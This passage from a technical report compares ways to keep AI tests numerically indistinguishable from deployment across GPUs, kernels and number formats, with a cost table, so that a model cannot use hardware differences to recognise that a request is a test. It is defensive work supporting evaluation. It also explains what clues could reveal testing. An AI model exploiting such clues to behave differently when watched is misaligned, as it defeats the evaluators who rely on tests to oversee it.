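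Proportional shares give the rarest platform the fewest runs, which makes faults there harder to find. Splitting the runs equally among the three platforms would raise the distance between testing and deployment from zero to about 0.17, which is still much less than the 0.5 in the original example. The developer could still weight each platform's failure rate by its traffic.

### Whether one stack for everything is realistic

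Wimbauer and colleagues argue that a unified stack is feasible in research but "unrealistic at production scale", because providers have different hardware budgets, speed requirements and model sizes. The engineering results so far support them for mixed fleets. ReproFuse comes closest, but it covers only three GPUs from one vendor, leaves out attention and doesn't use the chip's fastest circuits. Providers sometimes give up speed for correctness, as Anthropic did when it switched to exact top-k, but the slowdown in that case was minor.

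However, a developer who only wants to keep the hardware from revealing which requests are tests doesn't need a unified stack. It can keep its varied fleet and send tests to each type of system in the same proportions as deployment traffic. Wimbauer and colleagues were considering how to stop an outsider from identifying a provider's system, which would require every system to produce the same numbers.

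Wimbauer and colleagues also suggest hiding the differences by adding noise to the model's weights or inputs. If the developer added the same noise in testing and deployment, this might also prevent the model from detecting which chip it is running on. The noise would have to be strong enough to change the answers to some borderline questions. They consider this acceptable for most everyday uses but perhaps not for medical decisions.

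The costs below are measurements unless marked as calculated:

| Method | What it equalises | What remains | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the production configuration | Chip, number format, kernels, engine | Load and batch sizes, later updates | No published figure |
| Batch-invariant kernels in vLLM | Results at any batch size on one type of chip | Differences between chips and software versions | 62% more time |
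| Deterministic mode in SGLang | The same, plus random sampling with a fixed seed | The same | 34% more time on average |
| Full single precision | Nearly all replies | Tiny differences in the logits | Twice the memory and time of bfloat16 |
| LayerCast | Nearly all replies | Tiny differences in nearly all logits | 34% less memory than single precision |
| ReproFuse | Linear layers on three NVIDIA GPUs | Attention, other vendors' chips | 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast |
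| FP16 instead of bfloat16 | Nothing exactly, but rounding errors shrink | Most long replies still diverge | No extra memory, smaller number range |
| Identical training and rollout engines | The two engines used in training | Differences from the public service | No published figure |
| Equivalence test | Nothing, but it limits the difference in failure rates | Behaviour on other prompts | About 8,100 runs per stack (calculated) |
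| Tests spread over the fleet | Each platform's share of tests and traffic | Changes in the fleet, clues in the text | No extra runs |
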